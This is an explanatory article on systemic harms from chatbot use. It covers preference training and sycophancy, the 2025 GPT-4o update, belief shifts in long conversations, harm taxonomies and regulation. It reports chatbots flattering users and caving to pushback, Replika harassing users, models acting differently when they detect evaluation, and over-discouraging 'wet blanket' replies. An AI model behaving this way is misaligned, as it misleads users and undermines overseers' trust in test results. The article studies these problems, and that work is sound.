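# Systemic harms from chatbot interaction beyond hallucination and bias

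## How chatbots are trained and why they tend to agree with users

A chatbot is a language model that people use through conversation. Companies sell some chatbots as general assistants, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, and others as companions, such as Replika. Public criticism of chatbots has mostly concerned hallucination, in which a chatbot states something false or unsupported as if it were fact, and bias, a systematic difference in how it treats or portrays groups of people. Researchers have also proposed systemic harms, which fit neither description because they develop over a long run of exchanges, even if no single reply looks wrong. A person might rely on a chatbot's judgement instead of their own, grow surer of a false belief, come to depend on the chatbot for company, lose a skill, or drift towards the same ideas as everyone else who asked it.

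Chatbots tend to agree with users more than the facts warrant, and several arguments that chatbots cause systemic harm start from this tendency. Much of the tendency comes from how companies train chatbots.

### What a chatbot reads before it replies

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next piece, usually a word or part of a word. To write a sentence, the software picks a likely piece, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Developers first train the model on an enormous body of writing, which produces a base model that continues documents. If given a question, it may produce an answer or more questions, since lists of questions also occur in books and on web pages. Further training, called post-training, makes the model reply reliably.

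A conversation consists of turns, each of which is one message from the user or the chatbot. The model stays the same from turn to turn, but its context changes. The context is the text that the software feeds to the model before each reply. It consists of the company's standing instructions (the system prompt), as much of the earlier conversation as fits, including the chatbot's own replies, and any documents the user has added. If the chatbot endorsed a doubtful claim in its second reply, it generates its third from text that includes that endorsement.

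Memory features carry some of this across conversations. They save notes about the user or retrieve passages from old chats, then add them to the context of a new one. A user who complained about a sister in March may get advice in June that treats the complaint as background, even if the user hasn't mentioned it again.

### Preference training, step by step

Post-training usually begins with the base model learning to imitate good replies written by people or existing models. Preference training then adjusts the model to give the kind of answer people rate highly. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard procedure. A worker sees two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one, though in some versions another model does the marking. A second model, called the preference model, learns from many thousands of these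 comparisons to score answers. The chatbot then writes answers, the preference model scores them, and the training software adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. Human comparisons are still part of training frontier models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, lists "preference selection" among the jobs of the company's hired workers.

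In an invented example of how this can reward agreement, a user asks, "The Great Wall is visible from the Moon, so how wide must it be?" One reply accepts the premise and offers a width. Another explains that the premise is false. Suppose the base model accepts the premise 20% of the time, and 60 of 100 raters prefer the reply that accepts it, perhaps because it seems friendlier and answers what the user asked.

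The usual scoring rule, the Bradley-Terry model, turns that 60–40 split into a score difference of the natural logarithm of 60/40, about 0.41. Training then multiplies the probability of each reply by e^(β × score) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one, where β is how hard the training pushes towards high scores and away from the base model. For the two replies about the Wall, the odds of agreeing with the user start at 1 to 4 and grow by a factor of 1.5 for each unit of β. The chatbot agrees 27% of the time at β = 1, about 65% at β = 5, and about 94% at β = 10. With a large enough β, a mild preference for agreement among raters becomes the chatbot's normal behaviour.

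The formula comes from *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026). RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the procedure described above. The paper proves that training increases agreement with false beliefs exactly when agreeing replies are over-represented among the replies that the scores favour. Training can also reduce agreement. If 60 of the 100 raters had preferred the correction, the same push of β = 5 would have cut the rate of going along from 20% to about 3%. The size of the change also depends on the base model, since training has little to amplify if the model hardly ever goes along with the false premise. In their computational experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that the scores commonly favoured agreement, though not for every prompt.

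Sharma and colleagues tested whether human raters favour answers that agree with the user. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from a public set of comparisons collected by Anthropic and had GPT-4 label each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more empathetic. A statistical model using these labels correctly predicted the human choice for 71.3% of the pairs held back for testing. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, but the raters' preference for agreement seems to have been mild. No single feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about six percentage points, and the raters also favoured truthfulness. When Sharma and colleagues selected answers ever more strictly using the preference model for Claude 2, some forms of agreement rose and others fell, so more preference training does not always produce more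 agreement.

### Sycophancy and how researchers measure it

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user more than the facts warrant. This definition describes only the chatbot's replies and doesn't imply a motive, although in ordinary English a sycophant flatters to gain something. Measuring sycophancy is difficult because someone has to decide how much agreement the facts warrant.

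Sharma and colleagues mostly avoided that difficulty by holding the facts still and changing what the user says about them. They ran four tests on five assistants of the time, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta:

- Feedback: the user asks for comments on an argument, a poem or a solution to a mathematics problem, and in some versions adds that they like it, dislike it or wrote it. The assistants praised the same text more when the user liked it.
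- "Are you sure?": the assistant answers a factual question, and the user replies that they don't think that's right. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.
- Answers: the user suggests a wrong answer while saying they are really not sure of it. This lowered accuracy by up to 27%, the largest drop being for Llama 2.
- Mimicry: the user credits a famous poem to the wrong poet. The assistants often repeated the error, although they could name the right poet when asked.

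All five of those models are long obsolete, and the percentages are history. The tests have lasted better.

No answer key exists for whether a person behaved badly towards a friend, so a Stanford team led by Myra Cheng compared chatbots with people instead. According to *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026), a Korean essay on the study, the team put real requests for advice to 11 models and published the results in *Science* in March 2026. Human respondents endorsed the asker's actions 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 49 percentage points higher. English-language reports often say "49% more often", which would be a far smaller gap, but Lee points out that the figures are only consistent as percentage points. The team also took about 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, choosing ones where most commenters had ruled against the writer. The models sided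 with the writer in 51% of them. A majority of Reddit commenters is a weaker standard than a known fact, and strangers on a forum may be harsher than a wise friend would be, but it is hard to attribute a 49-point gap to harsh strangers alone.

Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, identified five main ways researchers measure sycophancy and objected that none of the research checks whether people perceive the replies as sycophantic. The choice of measure matters because a model can do well on one test and badly on another. Some evidence suggests that there are also different kinds of sycophancy within the models themselves. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, examined three supposed modes of sycophancy across 948 situations of social pressure. A classifier using only the text of the replies identified the mode just 57.8%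 of the time, but the three modes separated perfectly in the model's internal activity from the fourteenth layer onward. A training fix that removes one mode may therefore leave the others in place.

In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 saved versions of openly available models, from base model to release. The tendency to drop a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent from the base models but present in every post-trained version. When the objection named an alternative answer, most post-trained models gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. This is good evidence that post-training creates the tendency. It does not show that preference training in particular is responsible, because post-training also includes training models to imitate example replies. Yao and colleagues also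 found a second sycophantic behaviour with a different origin.

### The GPT-4o update and the cost of warmth

The best-known case of sycophancy in a released product began on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt in response on Sunday 27 April, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

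OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually detailed account of why an update made ChatGPT more sycophantic. OpenAI trains ChatGPT on several reward signals, which measure whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment, and because the changes shipped together, the separate effect of the thumbs signal can't be determined from this episode.

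The update did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy among its launch checks, and it sided with the users. If people tend to prefer agreement, training on their preferences will favor a sycophantic model, and so will a trial that measures whether they like it. The Stanford study found this preference in an experiment with 2,405 people. According to Lee, those who had talked with a sycophantic chatbot trusted it more and were keener to use it again.

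Besides raters' preferences, training for a warm tone can make chatbots more likely to agree with users. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took real conversations between people and chatbots, had the chatbot's replies rewritten to sound warmer without changing their content, and trained five models, including GPT-4o, to imitate the rewritten replies. They then asked the original and warm versions of each model factual and medical questions.

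The warm versions gave wrong answers more often than the originals, by 7.43 percentage points on average. The increase was 8.6 points on medical questions and 4.9 on general trivia. The gap was 11 points when the user's message stated a false belief, 11.9 when it expressed sadness but no false belief, and 12.1 when it combined a false belief with an expression of emotion.

Ibrahim and colleagues tried to rule out other explanations. Warm replies were shorter, but a gap of 6.99 points remained after controlling for length. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest model, which did worse on one test. In the most telling comparison, three models trained on the same conversations in a cold, terse style kept their accuracy, and one improved slightly. The training used imitation, without preference comparisons. A likely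 explanation is that warmth and agreement occur together in human writing, so a model that learns one also learns some of the other. The experiment does not show that every warm chatbot must be inaccurate, since a company could train a model both to be warm and to correct users.

### Models in 2026

Companies now test for sycophancy before release, and reported levels are falling. In June 2026 Anthropic described sycophancy in Claude Sonnet 5 as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6. It also reported a slight rise in "wet blanket" replies, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. Training a model to agree less risks producing such replies, which is a reason to measure both problems. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), a study of how chatbots respond to delusional users, found that in the ordinary chat interface, OpenAI's ChatGPT-5 was less sycophantic than ChatGPT-4o and reinforced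 delusions less.

Anthropic gets its figures largely from an automated audit. For each model, an investigating model runs about 4,100 sessions based on about 2,100 scenarios, many of them with simulated users, and a judge model scores the replies on several dozen qualities. Anthropic warns that the scores are mainly useful for comparing models. They do not measure how often real people receive sycophantic replies.

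A newer problem is that models increasingly recognize when they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that outsiders cannot tell how much this distorts the results. In 43% of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, a review of the model's internal activity suggested that it treated the situation as a test and that this affected a real choice. The figure for Claude Opus 5, an earlier model, was 32%. A low sycophancy score from such an audit may be accurate, but it deserves less confidence than it would have two years ago.

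### What changes as a conversation lengthens

Most of the tests above take one or two turns, but real conversations can run to hundreds, and each turn adds text that shapes the next reply. Some of this influence is useful, because a chatbot needs to take account of what the user has said. But short tests can't show whether its judgements hold steady as the text builds up.

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models to choose between opposing statements, gave them a task, and then asked again. In the debate task, two models from different companies took opposite sides on a moral dilemma or on whether to comply with an unsafe request. In the persuasion task, one model tried to persuade another over ten rounds of conversation. In the other two, a model read long texts by political authors or did its own research on them, and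 then answered political questions. The table gives the percentage shift in stated beliefs for the four models that did all four tasks.

| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 72.7 | 13.5 | 1.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 | 27.2 | 18.4 | 10.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 | 37.8 | 12.2 | 10.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 24.4 | 6.7 | 5.3 |

Argument shifted the models' views much more than reading did, though the questions also differed between the two. Geng and colleagues also had models choose actions that implied a stance. Stated opinions shifted in the first few rounds and then settled, while actions kept changing as the conversation got longer. Checking a chatbot's stated opinions early in a conversation could therefore miss a later change in its actions.

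These are 2025 models, and another model, rather than a person, did the persuading. An ordinary user argues less skilfully and may not be arguing at all. Some shifts are also justified, since a good argument should change an opinion. But a person who asks the same chatbot for a second opinion in the same conversation gets an answer already influenced by their own earlier messages.

Repeated objections add to this tendency. If a chatbot had a 20% chance of giving way each time the user pushed back, and those chances were independent, it would have a 67% chance of giving way at least once over five objections. The real chances are surely not independent, so the figure is not an estimate, but it illustrates how a model can look fairly firm in a two-turn test and much less firm over an evening of conversation.

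Testing whole conversations has its own difficulties. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* found large differences between the public chat interface and the programming interface that researchers usually use for automated tests. It also found that conversations with nearly the same overall amount of a behaviour could develop very differently. One might start badly and recover while another gets steadily worse, and an average would hide this. That matters for delusional spirals, in which confidence in a false belief grows as the chatbot keeps confirming it.

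Safeguards, the trained habits of refusing dangerous requests or steering a distressed person towards help, depend on the context, like all chatbot output. For each unsafe request in Geng and colleagues' debates, one model accepted and the other refused, so a change of position could equally mean that a model gave up its refusal or that it became stricter. OpenAI added reminders to take a break during long sessions and began passing sensitive conversations to safer models. In September 2026 it reported that GPT-6 Astra responds more safely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, when no single request is explicit and the danger emerges from the broader context. Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.1 about as safe as Mythos 5 in tests of harmful requests over several turns. These comparisons between successive models do not measure how much a safeguard weakens between the fifth and two-hundredth turns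 of the same conversation, which matters most for systemic harm.

### How many people use chatbots, and for what

In the spring of 2025, OpenAI reported in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. That figure covers only one product and is more than a year and a half old, so it is better used as a minimum than as an estimate of chatbot use today.

Personal uses are harder to count. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI wrote that people had begun to use ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice", which it had seen less of a year before, and that this had not been a main focus of its safety work. Ibrahim and colleagues write that millions of people turn to chatbots for advice, therapy and companionship, and that Replika and Character.ai design theirs for friendship and romance. None of this shows what share of conversations are personal or how long they run. With so many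 users, even rare effects involve a lot of people. A harm that reached one in ten thousand of ChatGPT's weekly users in 2025 would have reached 50,000 people.

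## What makes a harm systemic, and how existing lists divide the field

A harm from talking with a chatbot is systemic if it builds up over many exchanges and both the user's and the chatbot's behaviour contribute to it. The first condition holds if replacing any one of the chatbot's replies with a better one, with the rest unchanged, would still leave the person almost as badly off. The second holds if the harm would have been smaller had the chatbot replied differently throughout, and also smaller had the user acted differently, for instance by checking the chatbot's claims with a friend.

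Contributing to a harm here means being part of its cause, and it doesn't imply blame. A lonely person who writes to a companion chatbot every night contributes to their own dependence, much as drinking coffee late in the day contributes to insomnia. *The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls harm that emerges from the interaction in this way "co-constructed".

### Hard cases

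If a chatbot gives a user a recipe for a poison and the user follows it, the harm depends on that one reply, so it falls outside the definition, however severe it is. This is true even if the user first spent fifty turns wearing down the chatbot's refusal. The long conversation explains why the safeguard failed, but a filter that checks replies one at a time could still, in principle, prevent the harm.

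A hundred mild endorsements of a false theory count as a systemic harm. Suppose a user thinks there is a 1% chance that winning lottery numbers contain a coded message. The user mentions the idea a hundred times over two months, and each time the chatbot replies that there may be something in it. If the user treats each reply as weak evidence that multiplies the odds by 1.05, the first raises the probability from 1% to 1.05%. After a hundred, the odds have grown about 131-fold and the user thinks the theory 57% likely. Removing any single reply would only lower that to 56%.

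The numbers are invented, but they illustrate what the chatbot and the user each contributed. The chatbot never told the user that the theory was wrong. The user counted its hundred endorsements as a hundred pieces of evidence, although the chatbot generated many of them with its earlier endorsements in the context. A user who counted them as one opinion would have stayed close to 1%.

A reader absorbed in novels is a harder case. Don Quixote read so many romances of chivalry that he took himself for a knight. His case seems to meet both conditions, since the effect built up over many evenings and both he and the books contributed to it. One difference is that a novel's text stays the same whatever the reader does, while a chatbot's next reply depends on the user's last message. A chatbot might therefore have confirmed Don Quixote's belief that a barber's basin was a magic helmet.

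Flattering friends and social media feeds also adjust to the person they interact with, so this difference isn't unique to chatbots. *Affective AI Safety* (Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2026) cites the case of a teenager who died by suicide after a recommendation system had shown them more than 20,000 pieces of self-harm content, and argues that the harm lay in the accumulation and not in any single recommendation. Adjustment to the user also matters more for some harms than for others. A chatbot that writes a student's essays can weaken the student's writing without learning anything about the student, much as a calculator can weaken mental arithmetic. The definition of systemic harm therefore doesn't require adjustment to the user, and a systemic harm need not have begun with chatbots.

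The novels example also shows that absorption alone is not a harm, since many people read every evening and are better for it. A harm must leave someone worse off in a way that an observer could describe. Published lists of chatbot harms differ a good deal in how closely they examine whether this happens.

### What the published lists sort on

The best-known early list was published in 2021, before ChatGPT, by Laura Weidinger and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind. They sorted 21 risks of language models into six areas, one of which was human-computer interaction. In that area, they worried that people would take a fluent system for something like a person, rely on it too much and tell it things they would otherwise keep private. They also included a form of bias, the stereotypes that an assistant might spread by presenting itself as a woman. All of these risks arose in conversation. The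 list included overreliance when few people had a chatbot they could rely on, but it is now mostly of historical interest.

Zhang and colleagues classified harms by the chatbot's behaviour. They collected 35,390 excerpts of conversations with Replika that 10,149 users had posted on Reddit between 2017 and 2023, mostly as screenshots. Their first categories described bad outcomes, such as financial loss. When two researchers tested these categories on 400 excerpts, they found that the categories did not cover manipulation, sexual harassment or infidelity, so the team rebuilt them around what the chatbot did. The new version had 13 kinds of behaviour in six groups. Harassment and violence made up 34.3% of the harmful instances, and relational transgression, which covers disregard, control, manipulation and infidelity, made up 25.9%. The other groups were false information, verbal abuse and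 hate, encouragement of substance abuse or self-harm, and privacy violations.

Most of these behaviours can do their damage in one message. A second scheme in the same paper comes closer to systemic harm, because it takes account of who started the harmful behaviour and whether the chatbot took part directly or indirectly. This gives four roles:

- A perpetrator starts the behaviour and carries it out, as when Replika insulted users without provocation.
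- An instigator starts it and encourages the user to join in.
- A facilitator directly helps with something the user started.
- An enabler endorses what the user started, or fails to object. When one user praised the Nazi leader Heinrich Himmler, Replika replied, "I love him too".

The chatbot in the lottery example is an enabler. An unprovoked insult from a perpetrator does not meet the second condition for a systemic harm, because the user did nothing to bring it about.

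The excerpts can't show a harm building up. Users chose which moments to post, a typical excerpt contains only a few exchanges, and Zhang and colleagues did not study what happened to the users afterwards. GPT-4o did most of the sorting and probably applied the labels more freely than the researchers, who found harmful behaviour in 454 (23%) of the 2,000 randomly chosen excerpts they coded by hand, compared with 29% in the whole collection. Neither figure measures how often Replika behaved harmfully in ordinary conversations, or how often a current chatbot does.

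Other lists start from the effect on the person. For *From Lived Experience to Insight*, Chandra, Naik and colleagues (2024) surveyed 283 people and identified 21 negative psychological impacts in six groups. Several fit the definition of a systemic harm well, such as over-reliance, attachment to the chatbot, a preference for it over people, reinforced false beliefs and social withdrawal. Others, such as feeling discriminated against or spied on, can follow from one bad reply. The survey can't show how common any of these impacts is, because the main recruitment admitted only people who had lived with mental health problems and had already had a bad psychological experience with a chatbot. Some effects do seem to last, since 7.6% of the 290 experiences analysed had effects that persisted for up to a year or more.

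Chandra and colleagues also listed 19 chatbot behaviours and 15 features of the user's situation, then wrote short stories from the survey answers to show how behaviours, situations and harms combine. In two of the stories, a chatbot makes a harmful suggestion. One character loses trust in chatbots, while the other, who already struggles with body image, suffers physical harm. In another two, one chatbot refuses to help and the other talks a user out of trusting their own perceptions, and both users feel they have lost their individuality. The stories suggest that the same behaviour can lead to different harms, and different behaviours to the same harm, but because they combine several people's answers, they illustrate this more than they prove it. If that is right, a list of bad behaviours can't also serve as a list of harms.

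One response is to record both sides of the conversation. In *When Chatbots Accommodate*, Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave each user turn one of five labels: distress about outside events, internal distress, a request for help, the expression of a significant belief, or none of these. They gave each reply one of seven labels, ranging from pushback or referral to agreement with the belief. From about 47,000 turns with GPT-4.1, Character.AI and Replika, they estimated how likely each chatbot was to give each kind of reply to each kind of message. For the GPT-4.1 portion, 110 people talked with the model weekly for four weeks. Over that time, its replies changed in ways that grading them individually would not reveal: it asked distressed users fewer follow-up questions, and it increasingly responded to internal distress by setting boundaries or referring people elsewhere instead of challenging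 what they said.

The labels are imperfect. Two researchers labelling a test set agreed at a kappa of 0.66, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The model that labelled the full collection missed about two-thirds of the replies that the researchers had marked as pushback or referral. The labels also stop at the last message, which is a larger limitation for studying harm. Researchers can use them to tell whether a chatbot agreed with a belief, but not whether the user still held it more firmly a month later. A Stanford team's more detailed set of 28 message codes has the same limitation. Stanford University's *When AI relationships trigger 'delusional spirals'* (2026) reports that the team applied these codes to 19 conversations.

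*From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) records the warning signs of overreliance separately from evidence of harm. The paper notes that research on decision aids has a fairly clear threshold for overreliance, which is accepting the system's answer when it is wrong. Comfort has no wrong answers of that kind, and any limit on the amount would be arbitrary. The paper therefore counts emotional reliance as excessive when it becomes compulsive, exclusive or damaging to the person's autonomy.

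Of 114 Character.AI and Replika conversations donated by 110 adults, 63.2% contained at least one behaviour related to overreliance, while 10.5% (12 conversations) contained observable harm. If a list counted those behaviours as harms, the harm rate would be six times as high. Some of the gap could also be due to undercounted harm, since someone may stop seeing their friends without telling the chatbot.

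Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) derived the categories in *Move Fast and Mend Things* from complaints. The team, mostly at Google, used a language model to pick out 575,000 posts about AI harms from 5.7 million Reddit posts written between January 2025 and June 2026. The model then grouped the posts into 12 categories and 47 subcategories, and defined each subcategory by its mechanism, impact and boundary with neighbouring ones. General frustration was the largest category, at 45% of posts, followed by hallucinations and other inaccuracies at 16%. Psychological distress was third, at 14%, and included dependency, anxiety, severe mental health crises, and grief when a company withdraws a companion or changes its personality. These shares are approximate, because when the researchers checked a sample of the selected posts, they agreed that 70% were about AI harms.

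Complaints can reveal harms that experts overlook, such as grief over a discontinued companion, but they are much less useful for harms that the injured person can't see. None of the 47 subcategories describes people's ideas becoming more alike. A best man can't tell that his wedding speech resembles many others, so he doesn't post about it. Someone in a delusional spiral is also unlikely to complain that a chatbot has strengthened a false belief, at least until they stop believing it.

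Ifländer and colleagues, who sort harms by whether they develop over one turn, several turns or much longer, make a stronger version of this point. They argue that long use can reshape a person's emotional responses until the new ones seem entirely the person's own. That is plausible, but complaints and surveys would not reveal a change that the person affected can't notice. Unless researchers have another way to detect it, no evidence could count against the claim.

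### Lists that users make

Some people who have spent hundreds of hours with a chatbot have published their own lists, based on things that a short experiment misses. Beyer (2026), in *A Practitioner-Accessible Error Taxonomy for the Missing Layer of AI Safety Classification*, describes 22 patterns from more than 660 hours of legal research with Claude, including a catch-all called "novel pattern". Claude also helped write the list. Beyer sorts the patterns by presumed cause, such as training or the model's architecture, so that a complaint could reach the right engineers. Most are errors in the chatbot's work, such as citations that become less accurate as a document gets longer.

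A few of the patterns concern long conversations. In "prior decay", instructions from early in a conversation gradually lose influence. In "framing persistence", the chatbot adopts the user's framing even when that framing is wrong. These patterns describe the chatbot's contribution to a possible systemic harm but leave out the effect on the user. Beyer acknowledges that everything comes from one person's project, and reports that five predicted links between the patterns have never appeared. A list like this is a good source of hypotheses, and it would be stronger evidence if people in other fields recorded the same patterns without having read it.

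*Emergent Ethical Risks in AI Dialogue*, part of a web archive by another long-term user, is more ambitious and proposes six structural failures beyond hallucination and bias that change how users, models and societies form knowledge and ethics. The evidence is mostly the author's own exploratory dialogues, which the author says are not controlled experiments. *Foundational Warning*, another page of the archive, mentions recordings from early 2024, so at least some of the observations concern long-outdated models.

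Some of the archive's terms are new names for familiar things. *Mirroring Effect* defines its subject as a model reflecting the user's emotions instead of reasoning independently, which is close to sycophancy. Other terms change meaning from one passage to the next. In a table of threats in *Reflective Distortion and Reward Hollowing*, "epistemic collapse" means that a model trained to sound coherent and confident amplifies plausible falsehoods, which is hard to tell from hallucination. Later in the document, it describes users who stop looking to chatbots for accurate information and use them to reinforce their own feelings. The first could happen in a single reply, while the second might take years, and evidence for one would do little to establish the other.

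### Making "moral drift" testable

"Moral drift" is a more promising term from the same archive. *Moral Drift* defines it as the "gradual erosion of ethical reasoning structures within a system" that optimizes for emotional satisfaction, compliance or fluent rhetoric. *Reflective Distortion and Reward Hollowing* attributes it to the avoidance of moral complexity, and lists its results as ethical stagnation and the reinforcement of cultural blind spots. Both descriptions sound plausible, but neither is ready to be tested, because the first places the drift inside the chatbot and the second extends it to a whole culture.

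A researcher would therefore have to decide what drifts. It could be successive versions of a model, as a company trains each one on user ratings, or a single model during one conversation, as its context grows. It could also be the user over several months, or public opinion over decades. Each of these needs its own starting point and comparison.

To test a claim about one model during one conversation, a researcher could write thirty moral dilemmas and, before running the model, ask a panel to list the ten considerations that a good answer to each should mention. The model answers some dilemmas at the start of a conversation and others after eighty turns. In half of the long conversations, the simulated user seeks comfort and rewards agreement. In the other half, the user discusses gardening for the same number of words. The late dilemmas are unrelated to the earlier conversation, so the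 model has no good reason to omit any considerations. People who don't know which conversation an answer came from count the considerations it mentions.

If the model mentioned eight considerations at the start, five after eighty turns of comfort and eight after eighty turns about gardening, the result would support moral drift as the archive describes it. If the count fell to five in both conditions, long conversations would be making the answers worse in general, and emotional satisfaction would explain little of the decline. If it stayed at eight in both, the claim would be wrong for that model and that length of conversation. None of these results would show harm to users. To test for that, the researcher would need to have people reason about dilemmas on their own, before and after some months of using either this chatbot or a different one.

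The exercise adds four things that a usable category of harm needs and the original phrase lacked. These are a mechanism by which the exchanges cause the damage, a boundary that separates the harm from neighbouring problems, a measure that two people would apply in roughly the same way, and a result that would count against the category. The last is the easiest to leave out. For example, a subcategory in Rowe and colleagues' list has a mechanism and a boundary, but its size depends on how many people complain, and complaints could fall either because the harm had become rarer or because people had got used to it.

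### The names that laws and regulators use

A law must attach its duties to something a company makes or does, which affects how it describes a harm. The California Legislature's *SB 243*, which the governor approved in October 2025, regulates companion chatbots. The law firm ZwillGen quotes its definition, which covers systems that can meet a user's social needs, including by "being able to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions". The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* calls this definition slightly broader than the one in New York's 2025 law, which refers to a chatbot's ability to remember the user's history or start conversations unprompted. California's definition includes the first condition of systemic harm, the long run of exchanges, but treats it as a property of the product.

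One of the law's duties works on a much shorter timescale. According to *SB 300 (Padilla)*, the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of another bill, an operator must maintain a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which includes referring users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. This could stop a single harmful reply and might save a life, but a person could slowly give up their friends for a companion chatbot without ever triggering the protocol.

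In December 2025, 42 attorneys general wrote to the largest AI companies to demand stronger safeguards (Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General, *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General*, 2025). They represented 41 states and the District of Columbia, and their letter went to 13 companies (MediaPost, *AGs To Big Tech*). The letter opens by expressing concern about a rise in "sycophantic and delusional outputs" (Inside Investigator, *Tong, 41 other AGs turn to AI execs*).

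"Sycophantic" and "delusional" both describe outputs here, although a delusion is ordinarily something a person has. Fox Rothschild's *40 State AGs Warn Against Delusional LLM Outputs* (2025) explains that outputs are sycophantic when a model single-mindedly pursues human approval. This would be difficult to prove from a transcript, since a flattering reply looks the same whatever produced it, but comparing the reply with the facts is easier. The attorneys general, who numbered slightly more than the 40 in the title, also classed such outputs as "dark patterns", or designs that manipulate people into acting against their own interests, and warned that companies could be liable under existing state laws.

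Outputs are a sensible target for a regulator, because a company can change them and a court can read them. But a regulator who assessed each output separately would probably approve all hundred replies about the lottery.

### Five categories

Five kinds of harm meet both conditions and are specific enough to test. Each is named for what changes in a person or group, because the same chatbot behaviour can lead to different harms. The measures below are starting points.

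| Harm | How it builds up | What to measure | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handing over one's judgement | The user asks for verdicts on moral or personal questions, the chatbot supplies them, and the user stops thinking the questions through first | Decisions that the person later feels did not express their own values | Long-term users reject advice as readily as new users and regret no more of their decisions |
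| Reinforcement of false beliefs | The user keeps returning to a belief, the chatbot keeps confirming it, and the user counts each confirmation as new evidence | Confidence in the belief before, during and after the conversations | Confidence rises no more than it does with a chatbot that disagrees, or with none |
| Emotional dependence with less human contact | The user seeks comfort, the chatbot is always available and asks little in return, and the user turns to people less often | Distress or impairment without the chatbot, and time spent with other people | Heavy users manage well without it and see people as much as before |
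| Loss of skill | The chatbot does the work and the user stops practising | Performance without the chatbot | Users do as well unaided as similar people who never used one |
| Convergence of ideas | Many people ask similar questions, get similar answers and keep them | Variety across people's finished work | The work is as varied as that of people who did not use a chatbot |

Lists that began from different material include similar harms. The impacts that Chandra and colleagues drew from their survey include over-reliance, false beliefs and withdrawal from people. In *A broad taxonomy of AI chatbot harms caused to individual users*, Markham, Remfry and colleagues reviewed academic work and journalism from 2024 and 2025 and identified 11 groups of harms, including overdependency, effects on critical thinking and real relationships, and the standardisation of language, as well as misinformation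 and demographic bias. Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues (2026) argue in *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* that chatbots contribute to loss of skill and to more uniform knowledge. These works draw partly on the same literature, so their agreement is evidence that researchers take the harms seriously but only weak evidence that the harms occur.

Many serious problems fall outside the five categories. Sexual harassment by a companion chatbot and leaks of private data can each happen in a moment, and a single reply or security failure may fully explain them. Grief over a discontinued companion may begin the day the company shuts the service down, but it belongs under emotional dependence because it depends on an attachment that took months to form. The gradual reshaping of a person's feelings that Ifländer and colleagues describe could become a sixth category if someone found a way to measure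 it.

One person can fall into two categories, such as a man who spends his nights discussing a false theory with a chatbot and also stops seeing his friends. The boundary between handing over judgement and losing a skill needs the most care, since both involve letting the chatbot do the thinking. Taking the chatbot away usually shows which has happened, because someone who has only handed over their judgement can still make a sound decision, while someone who has lost the skill does badly. The disempowerment framework divides harms into distorted beliefs, value judgements and actions, and covers parts of the first two categories.

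Convergence fits the definition least well because the exchanges are spread across many people, each of whom may have asked the chatbot only once and been pleased with the answer. If a thousand students ask for a metaphor for time and most receive the same one, no student has an obvious complaint. The loss falls on people who read all the essays, and on anyone who might have learned something from a different metaphor.

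## How these harms differ from hallucination and bias

Hallucination, bias and systemic harm each require a different comparison to detect. Detecting a hallucination requires comparing a statement with the facts, and detecting bias requires comparing how a chatbot treats different groups. Detecting a systemic harm requires comparing a person's state before and after a series of exchanges or, for convergence, the work of many people before and after.

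Suppose a man spends two months discussing with a chatbot whether to leave his job and open a bakery. If the chatbot tells him that most bakeries keep 40% of their revenue as profit, that is a hallucination. If it encourages him but advises women with the same savings and plan to stay in their jobs, that is bias. Even if every figure it gives is correct and it encourages everyone equally, he may stop asking his wife and his accountant what they think, and sign a lease he would have turned down two months earlier. Checking the chatbot's figures or comparing its replies to men and women would not reveal this harm.

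### What the usual definitions cover

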